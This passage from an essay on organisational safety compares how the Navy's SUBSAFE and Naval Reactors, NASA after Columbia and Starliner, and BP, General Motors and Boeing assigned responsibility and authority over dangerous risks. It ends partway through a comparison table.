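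A better argument for SUBSAFE is the accident in January 2005, when USS San Francisco hit an undersea mountain near Guam at high speed. The collision crushed the bow and killed one sailor, but the pressure hull held and the crew were able to surface. SUBSAFE prepares submarines for this kind of emergency, though we cannot tell from one survival how an uncertified submarine would have done.

The record is also weaker evidence for independent safety offices than people often assume, because the Navy did not create the Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office until 1985, when certified submarines had already gone more than 20 years without a loss. The Navy had ordered a review of the whole programme in 1984, and the audits and inspections that followed found that after years of success people had become complacent and started to treat firm requirements as goals. To its credit, the Navy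 caught this before it lost another submarine, but the complacency had developed despite the programme's strict standards, signatures and audits.

The signatures can also be false. Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, admitted in 2021 to falsifying strength tests on steel castings for submarine hulls. She had falsified results for more than 240 batches between 1985 and 2017. The paperwork looked correct, so reviewers had little reason to doubt it, and the fraud came to light only when a colleague noticed altered records. No hull is known to have failed as a result.

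### Naval Reactors

SUBSAFE divides authority between offices, but Naval Reactors, which oversees the Navy's nuclear reactors, gives nearly all of it to one director, who is accountable for the reactors from design to disposal. The director sets the technical standards, approves designs, oversees the training of operators and inspects the ships. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the organisation and ran it for more than 30 years, argued that nobody had really been responsible unless you could identify the responsible person when something went wrong.

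Since Rickover left in 1982, directors of Naval Reactors have normally served for eight years. A director who expects to stay that long will probably still be in the job when a bad decision comes to light, and has less reason to please the people who decide promotions. The director also holds positions in both the Navy and the Department of Energy, which makes it harder for either to apply pressure alone. Naval Reactors' own representatives at shipyards and laboratories report directly to headquarters. According to the board that investigated the loss of Columbia, Naval Reactors managers are supposed to look for the opposing case themselves when nobody offers one.

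The Navy says it has more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. The US Army, which ran a much smaller programme, had an explosion at its SL-1 reactor in Idaho in 1961 that killed three operators. The two programmes differed in much more than who was in charge, so the contrast in their records may have other causes.

Concentrating authority also has drawbacks. An office responsible for one danger can make another worse. Thresher's crew probably could not restart the reactor quickly enough to drive the submarine to the surface, partly because of cautious procedures meant to protect the reactor. Naval Reactors introduced a faster restart afterwards. A director with so much authority is also hard to correct. In 1981, the crew of USS La Jolla briefly lost control of the submarine's depth during a sea-trial test that Rickover, then 81, was directing personally. The episode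 helped persuade the Navy Secretary to remove him.

### What the Columbia board found

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia 82 seconds after launch and struck the shuttle's left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage, but managers did not pursue the requests. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing during the return to Earth, and Columbia broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

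NASA officials told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble. According to the board's *Report Volume I* (2003), this was not true. Foam had been hitting shuttles for years, and the safety staff had accepted it without good engineering reasons.

The board thought funding was part of the problem. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, Congress made NASA set up separate safety offices, but their funding came from the programmes they were meant to oversee. After Challenger, the Rogers Commission tried to fix this by calling for a safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created an office at headquarters in July 1986 but gave its head no such authority, and safety staff at the field centres still depended on other programmes and centres for funding. Government auditors pointed this out in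 1990 and recommended central funding, which NASA had still not introduced when Columbia was lost.

Meanwhile the safety staff were losing the ability to check things for themselves. A contract that NASA began to introduce in 1996 transferred much of the responsibility for shuttle safety to a private company and removed tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections. In 2002 a task force suggested that a launch should need separate approval from NASA, the contractor and an independent safety body. The board agreed that an independent body should be able to stop a launch or intervene during a flight, though it did not think the task force's proposal was a perfect solution.

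Its own proposal was for an independent technical authority that would:

- set the technical standards for the shuttle and be the only body able to waive them;
- decide what counts as an anomaly;
- run the systems for analysing failures and reporting hazards;
- study trends, and how hazards in different parts of the shuttle might combine;
- verify independently that each shuttle was ready to launch;
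- approve the recertification that the shuttle would need to fly beyond 2010.

The authority would get its funding directly from NASA headquarters and would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own budget and direct control of the shuttle's safety staff.

The power to decide what counts as an anomaly was central to the accident. Managers had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem, so they did not respond to the strike on Columbia as they would have to a threat to the crew.

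### What NASA built instead

NASA announced changes to its safety organisation before the Columbia Accident Investigation Board had finished its work. The main change was the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, a group of specialists who investigate difficult technical problems but cannot stop a programme. At a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Science's *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2004), the committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, complained that the changes did not seem to address the problems the board had identified.

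The agency then moved closer to the board's proposal. It made its chief engineer the independent technical authority and adopted the Navy's system of warrants, under which named engineers controlled the standards for particular parts of the shuttle. In *Risk Analysis of NASA Independent Technical Authority* (2005), Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT simulated how this arrangement might develop. In some runs, the new authority worked well at first, but managers then concluded that safety was under control, attention and resources moved elsewhere, and the authority's influence collapsed. The result depends on assumptions about how managers behave, but the Navy's 1984 review had found the early part of the same pattern.

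Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator in 2005, soon replaced the warrant system with one that runs through the agency's field centres. Today there are three technical authorities, for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medicine. Each reports up to the administrator through a chain of command separate from the programmes, and is funded separately from them. Where a decision puts people at risk, the programme manager must formally accept the risk, the technical authorities must agree that it is acceptable, and the astronauts or their representatives must consent. The technical authorities have less power than the board proposed, because they share the decision with the programme.

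Someone at NASA who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or file a formal dissent. The dissenter and the decision-maker then write a joint document that sets out the facts they agree on, their two positions and the reasons for each. The managers and technical authorities one level up rule on the dissent. A dissenter who still disagrees can appeal to successive levels, up to the administrator. Under the rules, the dissent should preferably be resolved before anyone acts, but the programme manager may go ahead in the meantime if the next level up knows about it.

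Requiring both sides to agree on the facts is good because it stops a manager from summarising an engineer's objection badly and then rejecting the summary. An appeal path that ends with the administrator would also have helped in 1986, when Thiokol's objections never reached NASA's top officials. But a dissent is an appeal, so it does not stop the launch by itself.

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until the agency had redesigned another part of the tank's foam. Griffin overruled them, partly because a delay would have left less time for the later flights needed to finish the space station. Neither man appealed. They saw the danger as mainly to the vehicle, since the crew of a damaged shuttle could wait at the station for rescue. Discovery returned safely, but that proves little about whether the decision was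 right. In its favour, Griffin had heard the objections in full and gave his reasons publicly, so everyone knew who would be accountable for a failure.

### Starliner comes home empty

In 2014 NASA hired Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the space station. Boeing's Starliner capsule first flew with a crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on 5 June 2024. As they approached the station, five thrusters shut down and they no longer had full control of the capsule. The crew and controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and the capsule docked. Engineers then spent more than two months trying to work out whether the thrusters would fail again on the way home.

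They could not be sure, and on 24 August NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty. It landed safely in New Mexico two weeks later. Wilmore and Williams, who had expected a trip of a week or two, came home on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

At first this looked like a success for the system NASA had built after Columbia. Members of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that Congress created after the Apollo fire, had observed some of the deliberations. The panel wrote in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) that the technical authorities had an appropriate voice and that NASA had demanded proof that a return would be safe, instead of making dissenters prove it unsafe.

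NASA's own investigators were much more critical. They interviewed 66 people, from engineers to senior managers, and NASA published their 312-page report in February 2026. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) quotes interviewees who described shouting in meetings and compared arguing against Boeing's position to "pushing a rock uphill". Some felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, which the panel had praised the agency for avoiding. SpaceQ (2026) lists other findings, including unclear governance, selective sharing of data, and staff perceptions that leaders at Boeing and NASA's commercial crew programme were dismissive of dissent.

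The two accounts may describe different parts of the same summer. Panel members sat in on formal reviews, where people behave better because visitors are present, while the investigators asked staff afterwards about the rest of the work. The panel itself became more critical. In *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*, the journalist Stephen Clark (2025) reports comments by Charlie Precourt, a panel member and former astronaut. Precourt said that Boeing and the commercial crew programme had signalled that they expected the crew to return on Starliner, and that many staff believed their only task was to make that possible. He thought NASA should have ruled Starliner out unless engineers could show that the failures would not recur.

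Politics might also explain some of the change in tone. Jared Isaacman, who presented the report, had recently become administrator and blamed leadership failures up to and including his predecessor. He had also flown to space twice on capsules built by SpaceX, Boeing's competitor. But NASA says the investigators finished in November 2025, before he took office, so their findings are harder to dismiss as political than his speech is.

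The formal-dissent process played little part. According to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024), there were rumours of formal dissents in August, but officials said there was nothing to dissent from because NASA had not yet decided anything. They later described the decision to return Starliner empty as unanimous. This exposes a gap in the procedure, because a dissent needs a decision to object to, and for two months the engineers' real complaint was about an assumption that nobody had formally adopted. A named person could have closed the gap in June by stating in writing which return vehicle was the default and what evidence would change that.

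NASA also never declared a mishap or a "high-visibility close call" during the flight. A declaration would have made the safety office responsible for the investigation. According to Clark, the panel found that the lack of one left it unclear for too long who owned the risk and who had the authority to make decisions. Under NASA's rules, senior leaders judge whether an incident counts as a high-visibility close call, although the Columbia board had wanted the technical authority to decide what was an anomaly. NASA did not classify the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, until February 2026. The panel has recommended, according to NASA, that the agency require timely declarations in future.

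### The decision to launch

Bringing Starliner back empty was in some ways an easy decision, because another company's spacecraft was available, the station had room for two more people, and Starliner had already completed the test objectives that needed a crew. NASA's safety authorities did worse on the harder decision of whether to launch it with people aboard.

Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's earlier uncrewed flights. Tests before the first, in 2019, had suggested that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualification limits. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight anyway, "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues", according to investigators quoted in The Space Review. The propulsion system also lacked the required backup for leaving orbit. This flaw dated from early development, but nobody identified it until shortly before the crewed launch.

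The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel could not work out how NASA had decided to waive the failure-tolerance requirement for the thrusters on the crew module, the part of the capsule that carries the astronauts through re-entry. NASA apparently lacked the flight or test data to justify the waiver. One of those thrusters failed on the way home. Another could do its job, but investigators concluded that if that one had also failed, a crew aboard would have died. Sole control of waivers was one of the main powers the Columbia board had wanted for its technical authority, yet even close observers could not tell who had granted this waiver or why.

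The panel thought this thruster failure confirmed that NASA was wise to leave the astronauts behind. That seems too generous, because NASA had based its decision on a different set of thrusters, in the service module, and those got Starliner safely out of orbit. NASA was still right to keep the crew off, given what it knew in August, and would have been right even if everything had worked perfectly.

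The investigators traced part of the problem to the contract. NASA had chosen to buy a service from Boeing at a fixed price and leave the capsule's design largely to the company. Aerospace America quotes their conclusion that this left the agency without the knowledge "required to confidently certify a human-rated spacecraft". NASA had kept the formal authority to refuse certification but had lost much of its real authority, which depended on knowing the facts.

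### Vaughan's argument about culture

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is the best-known argument that reorganising offices will not be enough. After studying the records and interviewing participants, Vaughan concluded that NASA's managers had mostly followed the safety rules, and that this was why the case was so troubling. Many people had assumed that the managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to the schedule.

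The booster joint design allowed for no damage to the O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, hot gas eroded one by about a twentieth of an inch. Engineers cut deeper grooves in test rings, found that the rings still sealed, and judged the damage acceptable. When more damage appeared on later flights, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Every step went through the proper reviews and looked reasonable at the time. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to see a departure from its own standards as normal.

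If Vaughan is right, an independent office with sole control of waivers could still have let Challenger launch, because its engineers would have read the same analyses and probably shared the same view of acceptable damage. The Columbia accident supports her view, because NASA had reorganised its safety offices after Challenger and then became used to foam strikes in much the same way. Vaughan advised the Columbia board and helped to write its comparison of the two accidents.

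In her account, structure matters too, because budgets, schedules and the way information moves between offices help to produce the culture. That is why replacing a few managers changes so little. The Navy's experience suggests that structure can also help to correct a culture. In its 1984 review, outsiders compared the work with a written standard instead of with the previous year's work, and so caught a drift that the people involved had probably stopped noticing. Every year, staff in the submarine programme listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Naval Reactors taught its staff about Challenger as well, and in May 2003, three months after Columbia, it gave 45 senior NASA managers a seminar on it.

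### Handing over safety, and losing touch

Another worry is that programme staff will leave safety to the central office. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, but the Nimrod safety case shows that it can. People there were reassured by an adviser who had not read the reports. The Navy guards against this mainly by making the programme manager vouch for the submarine in front of the people who could refuse it. With Starliner, responsibility shifted towards the contractor instead. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel saw confusion between a Boeing-led meeting that assessed the data and a later NASA board that asked for more analysis. It warned that choices about risk could pass to contractors by default.

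Central experts can also lose touch with the work. In *Autonomy, Interdependence, and Social Control* (1990), Vaughan described how, before Challenger, NASA's internal safety staff knew the work but depended on the people they were checking, while the outside safety panel was independent but saw too little. Something similar may have happened in 2024, when the panel watched the formal Starliner meetings but missed much of what staff later told investigators.

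The Navy reduces this problem by keeping its experts close to the hardware. Sullivan testified that many designers and senior managers go to sea on a submarine's trials, which gives them a personal reason to get the details right. This practice takes a lot of skilled people, and in 2003 he was already worried that staff cuts would leave the Navy with too few. NASA now has the same problem, and SpaceQ reports the panel's warning that budget cuts will shrink the agency's staff to its smallest size since 1960. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems* (2026), the panel wants technical authorities to have adequate resources, steady support from leaders, and independence from cost and schedule.

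### One customer and no rival

A company might object that none of this applies to it. Sullivan himself attributed some of the submarine programme's uniformity to its single mission or product line. The Navy is also both the regulator and the customer. If a submarine leaves the yard two months late, Congress pays for the delay, and no competitor sells one in its place.

Even without market rivals, the Navy faces pressure to deliver. It inspected Thresher's joints only as far as it could without delaying the ship, and it sent Scorpion to sea with safety work outstanding. Pressures other than competition can therefore weaken a safety office, and some of the Navy's methods should carry over to companies. Any company can stop a product manager from waiving a safety limit. At the battery company, the head of safety could control the limit for hot packs, while the head of bikes would still have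 to sign for the release.

Starliner is closer to the commercial case, and competition had mixed effects there. Boeing had to pay for overruns itself and had recorded losses of $1.6 billion on the programme by September 2024, so it had a strong interest in a successful flight. NASA wanted two working suppliers and now accepts that this goal influenced its engineering and operational decisions. Investigators identified a culture that accepted more risk to keep the second supplier going as one root cause. But the same policy had given NASA a SpaceX capsule that could bring the crew home, and refusing to use Starliner would have been far harder without it.

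The battery company has no such spare. If the head of safety holds back the charging software for four weeks, the shops will fill the space with another firm's bikes, and some of those customers will not come back.

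## Industrial companies: safety against production at BP, General Motors and Boeing

Most firms that sell dangerous products are more like the battery company than the Navy, because they have rivals and pay managers partly for output. BP, General Motors and Boeing all had disasters under these conditions, and all three responded by creating a senior safety post. Paying for output can lead even a well-meaning manager who is responsible for both output and safety to give safety less weight.

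### Bonuses and work that is hard to measure

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure.

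Suppose the head of bikes will happily work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and does not mind how they divide the time. The company asks for 30 hours on sales and 10 on battery testing, and gets them. It then adds a bonus for sales, so the head of bikes gives up an hour's bonus for every hour spent testing. In the simplest version of the model, where one hour's work is as tiring as another, all the testing stops and the company might get 45 hours on sales.

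The company could pay a bonus for safety as well. The head of bikes will do both kinds of work only if an hour of each earns the same. But a year without fires is mostly luck, and people who dislike risk want extra pay to accept an income that depends on luck. In the model, the extra cost of a bonus is

½ × r × a² × σ²

where a is the bonus rate, r is how strongly the employee dislikes risk, and σ² is the variance of the measure, or how much it moves for reasons other than effort. If the safety measure has 100 times the variance of the sales figure, the same bonus rate costs 100 times as much. The company may then do better to lower both rates. If it can't measure safety at all, its best contract can be a fixed salary with no bonus for anything.

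Real managers also care about the people who ride the bikes and want to stay out of court, so few would drop safety entirely. But the more a company pays managers for output, the more it relies on their conscience for everything else, including safety.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that each task should belong to one person, and that employers should put easily measured tasks in one job with strong bonuses and the rest in another with weaker bonuses. This supports having a single owner for safety, but that owner should not be the person who runs the business. That contradicts the airlines' principle that whoever runs the business answers for its safety.

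The argument works best for tasks that a company can separate, such as running a machine and maintaining it. Battery testing can be separated in this way, but holding the software for four weeks can't, because the same decision gives up four weeks of sales. Splitting the job would leave two people with different pay incentives arguing over one decision. A company that prefers to keep one owner can instead use the model's other remedy and weaken the reward for the competing task or restrict what the manager may do. For example, it could cut the spring sales bonus or forbid the head of bikes to waive the temperature limit.

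### BP before Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded. The explosion killed 15 people, all contractors working in or near trailers beside the unit, and injured about 180.

In *Failure to Learn* (2008), Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, blamed BP's decentralisation, which he argued had kept head office from seeing the risk. BP treated its sites as separate businesses, each with its own commercial targets. According to Engineers Ireland's *Texas City refinery explosion*, head office did little to supervise them except check that they met their cost-cutting targets. BP had centralised control of money but not of process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic leaks. A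 refinery manager could cut maintenance and show the saving in that year's accounts, and nobody senior in London was responsible for checking how the cut had affected the risk of an explosion.

An independent panel that reviewed BP's American refineries reached a similar view in 2007. Refinery managers were clearly responsible for output, but the panel found that BP had given them a lot of discretion without clearly defining what they had to do about process safety, which includes preventing explosions, or who was accountable for it.

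Bonuses probably made this worse. US investigators found that costs made up about half of the refinery's bonus formula and safety about a tenth. The safety part was based on the injury rate, which mostly reflects slips, falls and cuts, so managers had a small reward for preventing minor accidents and almost none for preventing a major one. Injuries had been falling before the explosion, which may have wrongly reassured people.

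### A safety function with the power to intervene

BP appointed a head of safety after Texas City but kept most of its decentralised structure. The Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico was about six weeks behind schedule when it blew out under the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon on 20 April 2010. The explosion and fire killed 11 people, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

*How do organizational structures impact operational safety?*, by Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo, summarises a more specific argument about this accident from Hopkins's *Disastrous Decisions* (2012). BP's engineers reported to the line managers responsible for cost and production. When an engineer proposed a safer method, the manager could weigh it against the cost before a more senior engineer had judged whether it was necessary. Head office still had experts, but they wrote guidelines and did not check whether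 anyone followed them.

Bob Dudley, BP's incoming chief executive, announced a new Safety and Operational Risk function in September 2010. According to EHS Today's *BP Creates New Safety and Risk Division* (2010), the function could intervene in all of BP's technical activities, placed its own experts in refineries and exploration projects, and audited whether units followed common standards. Its head, Mark Bly, reported directly to Dudley. Claims Journal (2010) quotes a BP spokesman saying that Bly would have a stronger role than earlier safety chiefs because his representatives in each business could step in themselves. Another spokesman described the procedure slightly differently to The Wall Street Journal (2010), saying that staff who found a breach of standards would go to Bly, who could stop the work.

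BP told the Journal that these procedures would have prevented the Deepwater Horizon accident, because specialists could have vetoed the decisions that caused it. That is doubtful, because the crew and BP's managers on the rig misread a pressure test that should have warned them the well was not sealed. A specialist who accepted their explanation would have had no reason to use the veto.

Dudley also changed pay. Fortune's *A visit with BP's new CEO* (2011) reports that bonuses for the last quarter of 2010 depended only on safety. In the multitask model, this removed the reward for the competing task, at least for three months. It could not make safety easier to measure, because even a badly run refinery will usually go a quarter without an explosion.

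The new function was fully operational by June 2011, according to PropertyCasualty360's *BP's Massive New Safety Program Now Operational* (2011). BP does not appear to have published how often the function's staff used their power to intervene.

In February 2020, BP's new chief executive, Bernard Looney, reorganised the company into 11 teams, whose heads made up its leadership. BP (2020) announced that the safety and operational risk team would move into Innovation and Engineering, which also ran the company's venture investments. The move kept the safety team out of the production business but put another executive between it and Looney. After a further reorganisation in 2024, Oil and Gas Investor's *BP Restructures, Reduces Executive Team to 10* lists five central functions: finance, technology, strategy and sustainability, people, and legal. BP still had safety staff, but safety was no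 longer a separate top-level function.

BP is reorganising again under Meg O'Neill, who took over on 1 April 2026 as its fifth chief executive since 2020 (Hydrocarbon Processing, *bp's new CEO to simplify company structure into upstream, downstream units*, 2026). In 2010, Dudley had split the oil-producing side of the company into exploration, development and production, partly to strengthen technical expertise. The 2026 structure puts all three back in one division (Hydrocarbon Engineering, *BP simplifies organisational structure*). A safety chief's power to stop work depends heavily on the chief executive's support, and BP's safety staff have had to win that support from five people in about six years, while a director of Naval Reactors normally serves for eight years.

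BP's own figures show no sign that moving the safety function in 2020 made safety worse. BP's *Safety* reports 39 significant leaks and similar process safety events in 2023 and 38 in 2024, after a general fall over 12 years. The most serious kind fell from nine to three. BP's annual report gives a total of 27 for 2025, but if such events happen independently, a fall from 38 to 27 could easily be due to chance. The 2024 figures also leave out several businesses that BP had recently bought, and counts of leaks are a poor guide to the chance of a catastrophe. In September 2022 a fire killed two workers at the refinery BP then operated near Toledo, Ohio, but one accident can't show that the 2020 move did harm.

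### Three incidents at another oil company

Monteiro and colleagues, including Hopkins himself, tested his argument about decentralisation using fieldwork from 2016 and 2017 at a different oil company, which they do not name.

The company's policy made business and operational managers accountable for hazards. Its most senior safety specialist was two levels below the chief executive, and the safety manager in each production unit reported to the head of that unit. Headquarters could advise and audit but did not have to be involved in a unit's decisions. The human resources manager in each unit, by contrast, reported to headquarters, so the company knew how to make a function independent of the units but had not done so for safety.

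The first incident involved two production facilities that had each lost the only spare pump in a safety system. Staff at one treated the loss as a change that needed a risk assessment and paid for an expensive temporary backup. Staff at the other filled in a form, concluded that nothing had changed, and kept operating for almost two months with no extra protection. The regulator noticed the difference and shut down the second facility.

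The second incident was a fire. A revised company standard required crews on certain jobs to separate the gas from the fluid coming out of a well and burn the gas off. One production unit lacked enough equipment, so its managers approved an exception whose only safeguard was monitoring the gas with portable detectors. They never consulted the experts who had written the standard, and they approved three similar exceptions within two months. On one job nobody monitored the gas, and two hours after the work began it caught fire and severely injured two operators.

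In the third case, crews were saving time before maintenance shutdowns by removing and replacing bolts on pipe joints that were still under pressure. Two senior production leaders had asked a safety expert from headquarters to look for bad practices. The expert found that the procedure left out important requirements of an industry standard and recommended stopping it immediately. The leaders agreed, although the delay was expensive.

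The fire is the best evidence for Hopkins. Managers under production pressure waived a technical standard for themselves, as Mulloy did before Challenger, and an outside engineer might well have objected. The pumps are more ambiguous evidence, because the facility that handled the problem well had the same decentralised structure as the one that didn't. The bolts fit his argument even less well. The faulty procedure came from a technical department that served the whole production business, and line managers stopped it. Monteiro and colleagues reply that a company can't count on having such attentive leaders.

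They also found that because there were two safety departments, staff who disliked the advice of an expert in one sometimes asked an expert in the other. The experts had to meet informally to avoid contradicting each other. Centralising safety may therefore work poorly unless the organisation also decides whose answer is final.

The study has no centralised company for comparison, and the researchers chose the incidents to illustrate their argument. One possible comparison is ExxonMobil, which tightened central control of safety after the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989 and which many people in the industry regarded as a model. Its refinery in Torrance, California, still had an explosion in 2015 that threw heavy debris close to a tank of highly toxic acid. Central control may lower the risk of such accidents, but these four cases cannot show by how much.

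### General Motors and the ignition switch

BP's refinery managers at least had clear authority over their sites. At General Motors, one committee after another considered a deadly fault for about a decade, and nobody was responsible for resolving it.

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small GM cars turned too easily, so a knee or a heavy key ring could knock it out of position while the car was moving. The engine, power steering and power brakes would then cut out, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. GM eventually recalled 2.6 million cars over the fault, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

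GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate. His 2014 report found that Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer in charge of the switch, approved it in 2002 although it did not meet GM's specification for turning force. Drivers and journalists reported stalling around the time the Cobalt went on sale in 2004. Engineers opened an inquiry that November and closed it four months later, because every solution they considered would take too long or cost too much.

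General Motors staff gave cost so much weight because they had classed stalling as a customer convenience issue. A driver could still steer and brake a stalled car, with effort, and the engineers did not realise that the airbags would also be off. According to an internal email from 2005, which Congress later released, a better ignition switch would cost about 90 cents a car and save 10 to 15 cents in warranty claims. Fitting it to 2.6 million cars would have cost only about $2.3 million, plus new tooling. But the comparison of cost with warranty savings left out the deaths, because nobody had connected them with the switch.

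Several later groups looked at the problem and also failed to solve it. In 2006 DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number, so investigators who later noticed that newer cars were safer couldn't see why. In 2007 a Wisconsin police officer correctly linked the switch to airbags that had failed in a fatal crash, and his report sat in GM's files for years. An engineer working for a dead driver's family took old and new switches apart in 2013 and found the difference. GM still did not order a recall until January 2014.

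Valukas wrote that the issue had passed through an astonishing number of committees and that "no single person owned any decision." Staff described the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan that nobody intends to carry out, and the "GM salute", in which people cross their arms and point at others. Both habits are familiar results of shared responsibility. Some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they thought GM's lawyers did not want any, which made it even harder to find out who had decided what.

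Naming more owners might not have helped, because the switch already had one. DeGiorgio was responsible for it as a part and another group understood the airbags, but nobody was responsible for how the two interacted.

In March 2014 GM appointed Jeff Boyer as vice-president for global vehicle safety, responsible for safety from a vehicle's design through to recalls. He reported to the head of vehicle engineering but also briefed the chief executive, Mary Barra, and the board. GM dismissed 15 employees, added investigators and set up a programme for staff to report safety concerns. It announced 84 recalls that year, covering about 30 million vehicles. Some of these recalls must have been overdue, and fear may have led GM to make others that were unnecessary.

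Later decisions tested the new system. From 2016 GM repeatedly asked the US road safety regulator to excuse it from replacing airbag inflators made by Takata, whose products had exploded in other companies' cars. GM argued that tens of thousands of its inflators had deployed without one rupturing. This was real evidence, but GM also had a financial interest in avoiding a recall. The regulator rejected the argument in November 2020 and required GM to recall about six million vehicles, at a cost of around $1.2 billion.

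The other test closely resembles the battery company's problem. In November 2020, GM recalled about 69,000 Chevrolet Bolt electric cars whose batteries could catch fire, and it later offered software to detect faulty packs. By July 2021, two cars that had received the fix had caught fire. GM and its supplier traced the fires to manufacturing defects in the cells, and in August GM extended the recall to every Bolt it had built, more than 140,000 cars. The first fix led to a false release, but GM corrected it within months, whereas it had taken ten years to correct the ignition switch. It helped that burning cars are easier to notice than airbags that fail to deploy, and that the supplier agreed to pay most of the cost.

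### Boeing's engineers and the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner. The law allows it to delegate much of the work to employees of the manufacturer, who check and approve designs on the FAA's behalf. Until 2009 the FAA appointed these employees at Boeing individually, and they dealt directly with the agency. Since then Boeing has chosen and managed them through an internal unit, and the FAA has supervised the unit as a whole.

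The engineers were therefore supposed to judge a design as the regulator would, while Boeing decided their pay and promotion. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, Boeing had about 1,500 of these engineers, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff. In Boeing's 2016 survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

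Boeing was then developing the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus. The MAX had larger engines, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on one sensor at a time. When the sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, and again on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

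Boeing wanted to promise airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 would not need simulator training for the MAX. It had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if they did. Anyone who described MCAS as new and important put that promise at risk. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, and considered the result catastrophic. Some of the engineers who acted for the FAA knew of this, but the House committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In 2015 an engineer asked whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the design.

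The programme's owners were its general manager and chief project engineer. They had approved the main decisions, but told the committee that they had not known some important technical details of MCAS. They were responsible for cost and schedule as well as for the aircraft, so they had conflicting goals as well as missing information. On the night before the Challenger launch, the people who could stop it had likewise not heard what some of the engineers knew.

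### Boeing after the crashes

Boeing began to reorganise in 2019, setting up a board committee on safety and a safety organisation, and having its engineers report to the chief engineer instead of to the heads of business units. In 2021 it appointed Mike Delaney as its first chief aerospace safety officer. His job was to run the company's safety management system (procedures for finding risks, reducing them and checking the results) and to oversee the channels through which employees report concerns. Boeing presented the post mainly as a way to find risks and bring them to the people in charge, and did not mention a veto over designs or deliveries.

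Congress had ordered an independent review of Boeing's safety culture. The expert panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, interviewed more than 250 people and published its report in February 2024. It found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety. Many employees could not explain the safety management system, and some doubted that it would last. Employees were also unsure that the company would keep their reports confidential. The panel thought Boeing's changes to the reporting line had made the engineers who act for the FAA more independent, but said managers could still retaliate against them through pay and furlough rankings.

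Boeing had another serious accident before the report came out. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The aircraft landed safely with 177 people aboard, some with minor injuries. Four bolts that should have held the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug in September 2023 so that some rivets could be repaired, and nobody had put the bolts back.

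The National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in 2025. Boeing required workers to create a record whenever they removed a part, but nobody created one for the plug. The record would have triggered an inspection after the plug was refitted. Only one member of the 24-person door team had opened a plug before, and that person was on holiday. The investigators never established who had closed the plug. The board blamed Boeing for not giving workers the training, guidance and supervision they needed to follow the procedure. Audits had found problems with removal records for about ten years, but Boeing's safety management system had not led the company to fix them. The board also criticised the FAA's oversight.

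Naming an owner for each removed part might have prevented this. The Navy's rule that a submarine job without a record does not count as done would also have stopped the aircraft, if somebody had noticed that the job existed. A veto held by the chief safety officer would not have helped, because no decision about the plug ever went to an executive.

Pressure on the engineers who act for the FAA also continued. In September 2025 the agency proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for hundreds of quality violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed one of these engineers to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule, although the engineer had judged that the aircraft did not meet the standards. The engineer's judgement is a good sign, but the alleged pressure came more than two years after Boeing had appointed a chief safety officer.

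The FAA nevertheless renewed Boeing's authority to act on its behalf for three years from June 2025, and in September it began letting the company issue final safety certificates for some aircraft again. Boeing set up its safety management system voluntarily, but federal rules now require large aircraft manufacturers to have a compliant one by May 2027. Each manufacturer must also name an accountable executive who controls money and staff, so in 2026 Boeing is preparing to have both a central safety office and a named owner at the top.

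### Comparing the failures

| Failure | Who owned the danger | Senior safety post at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Texas City, 2005 | A site manager with cost targets and unclear duties | None reporting to the chief executive |
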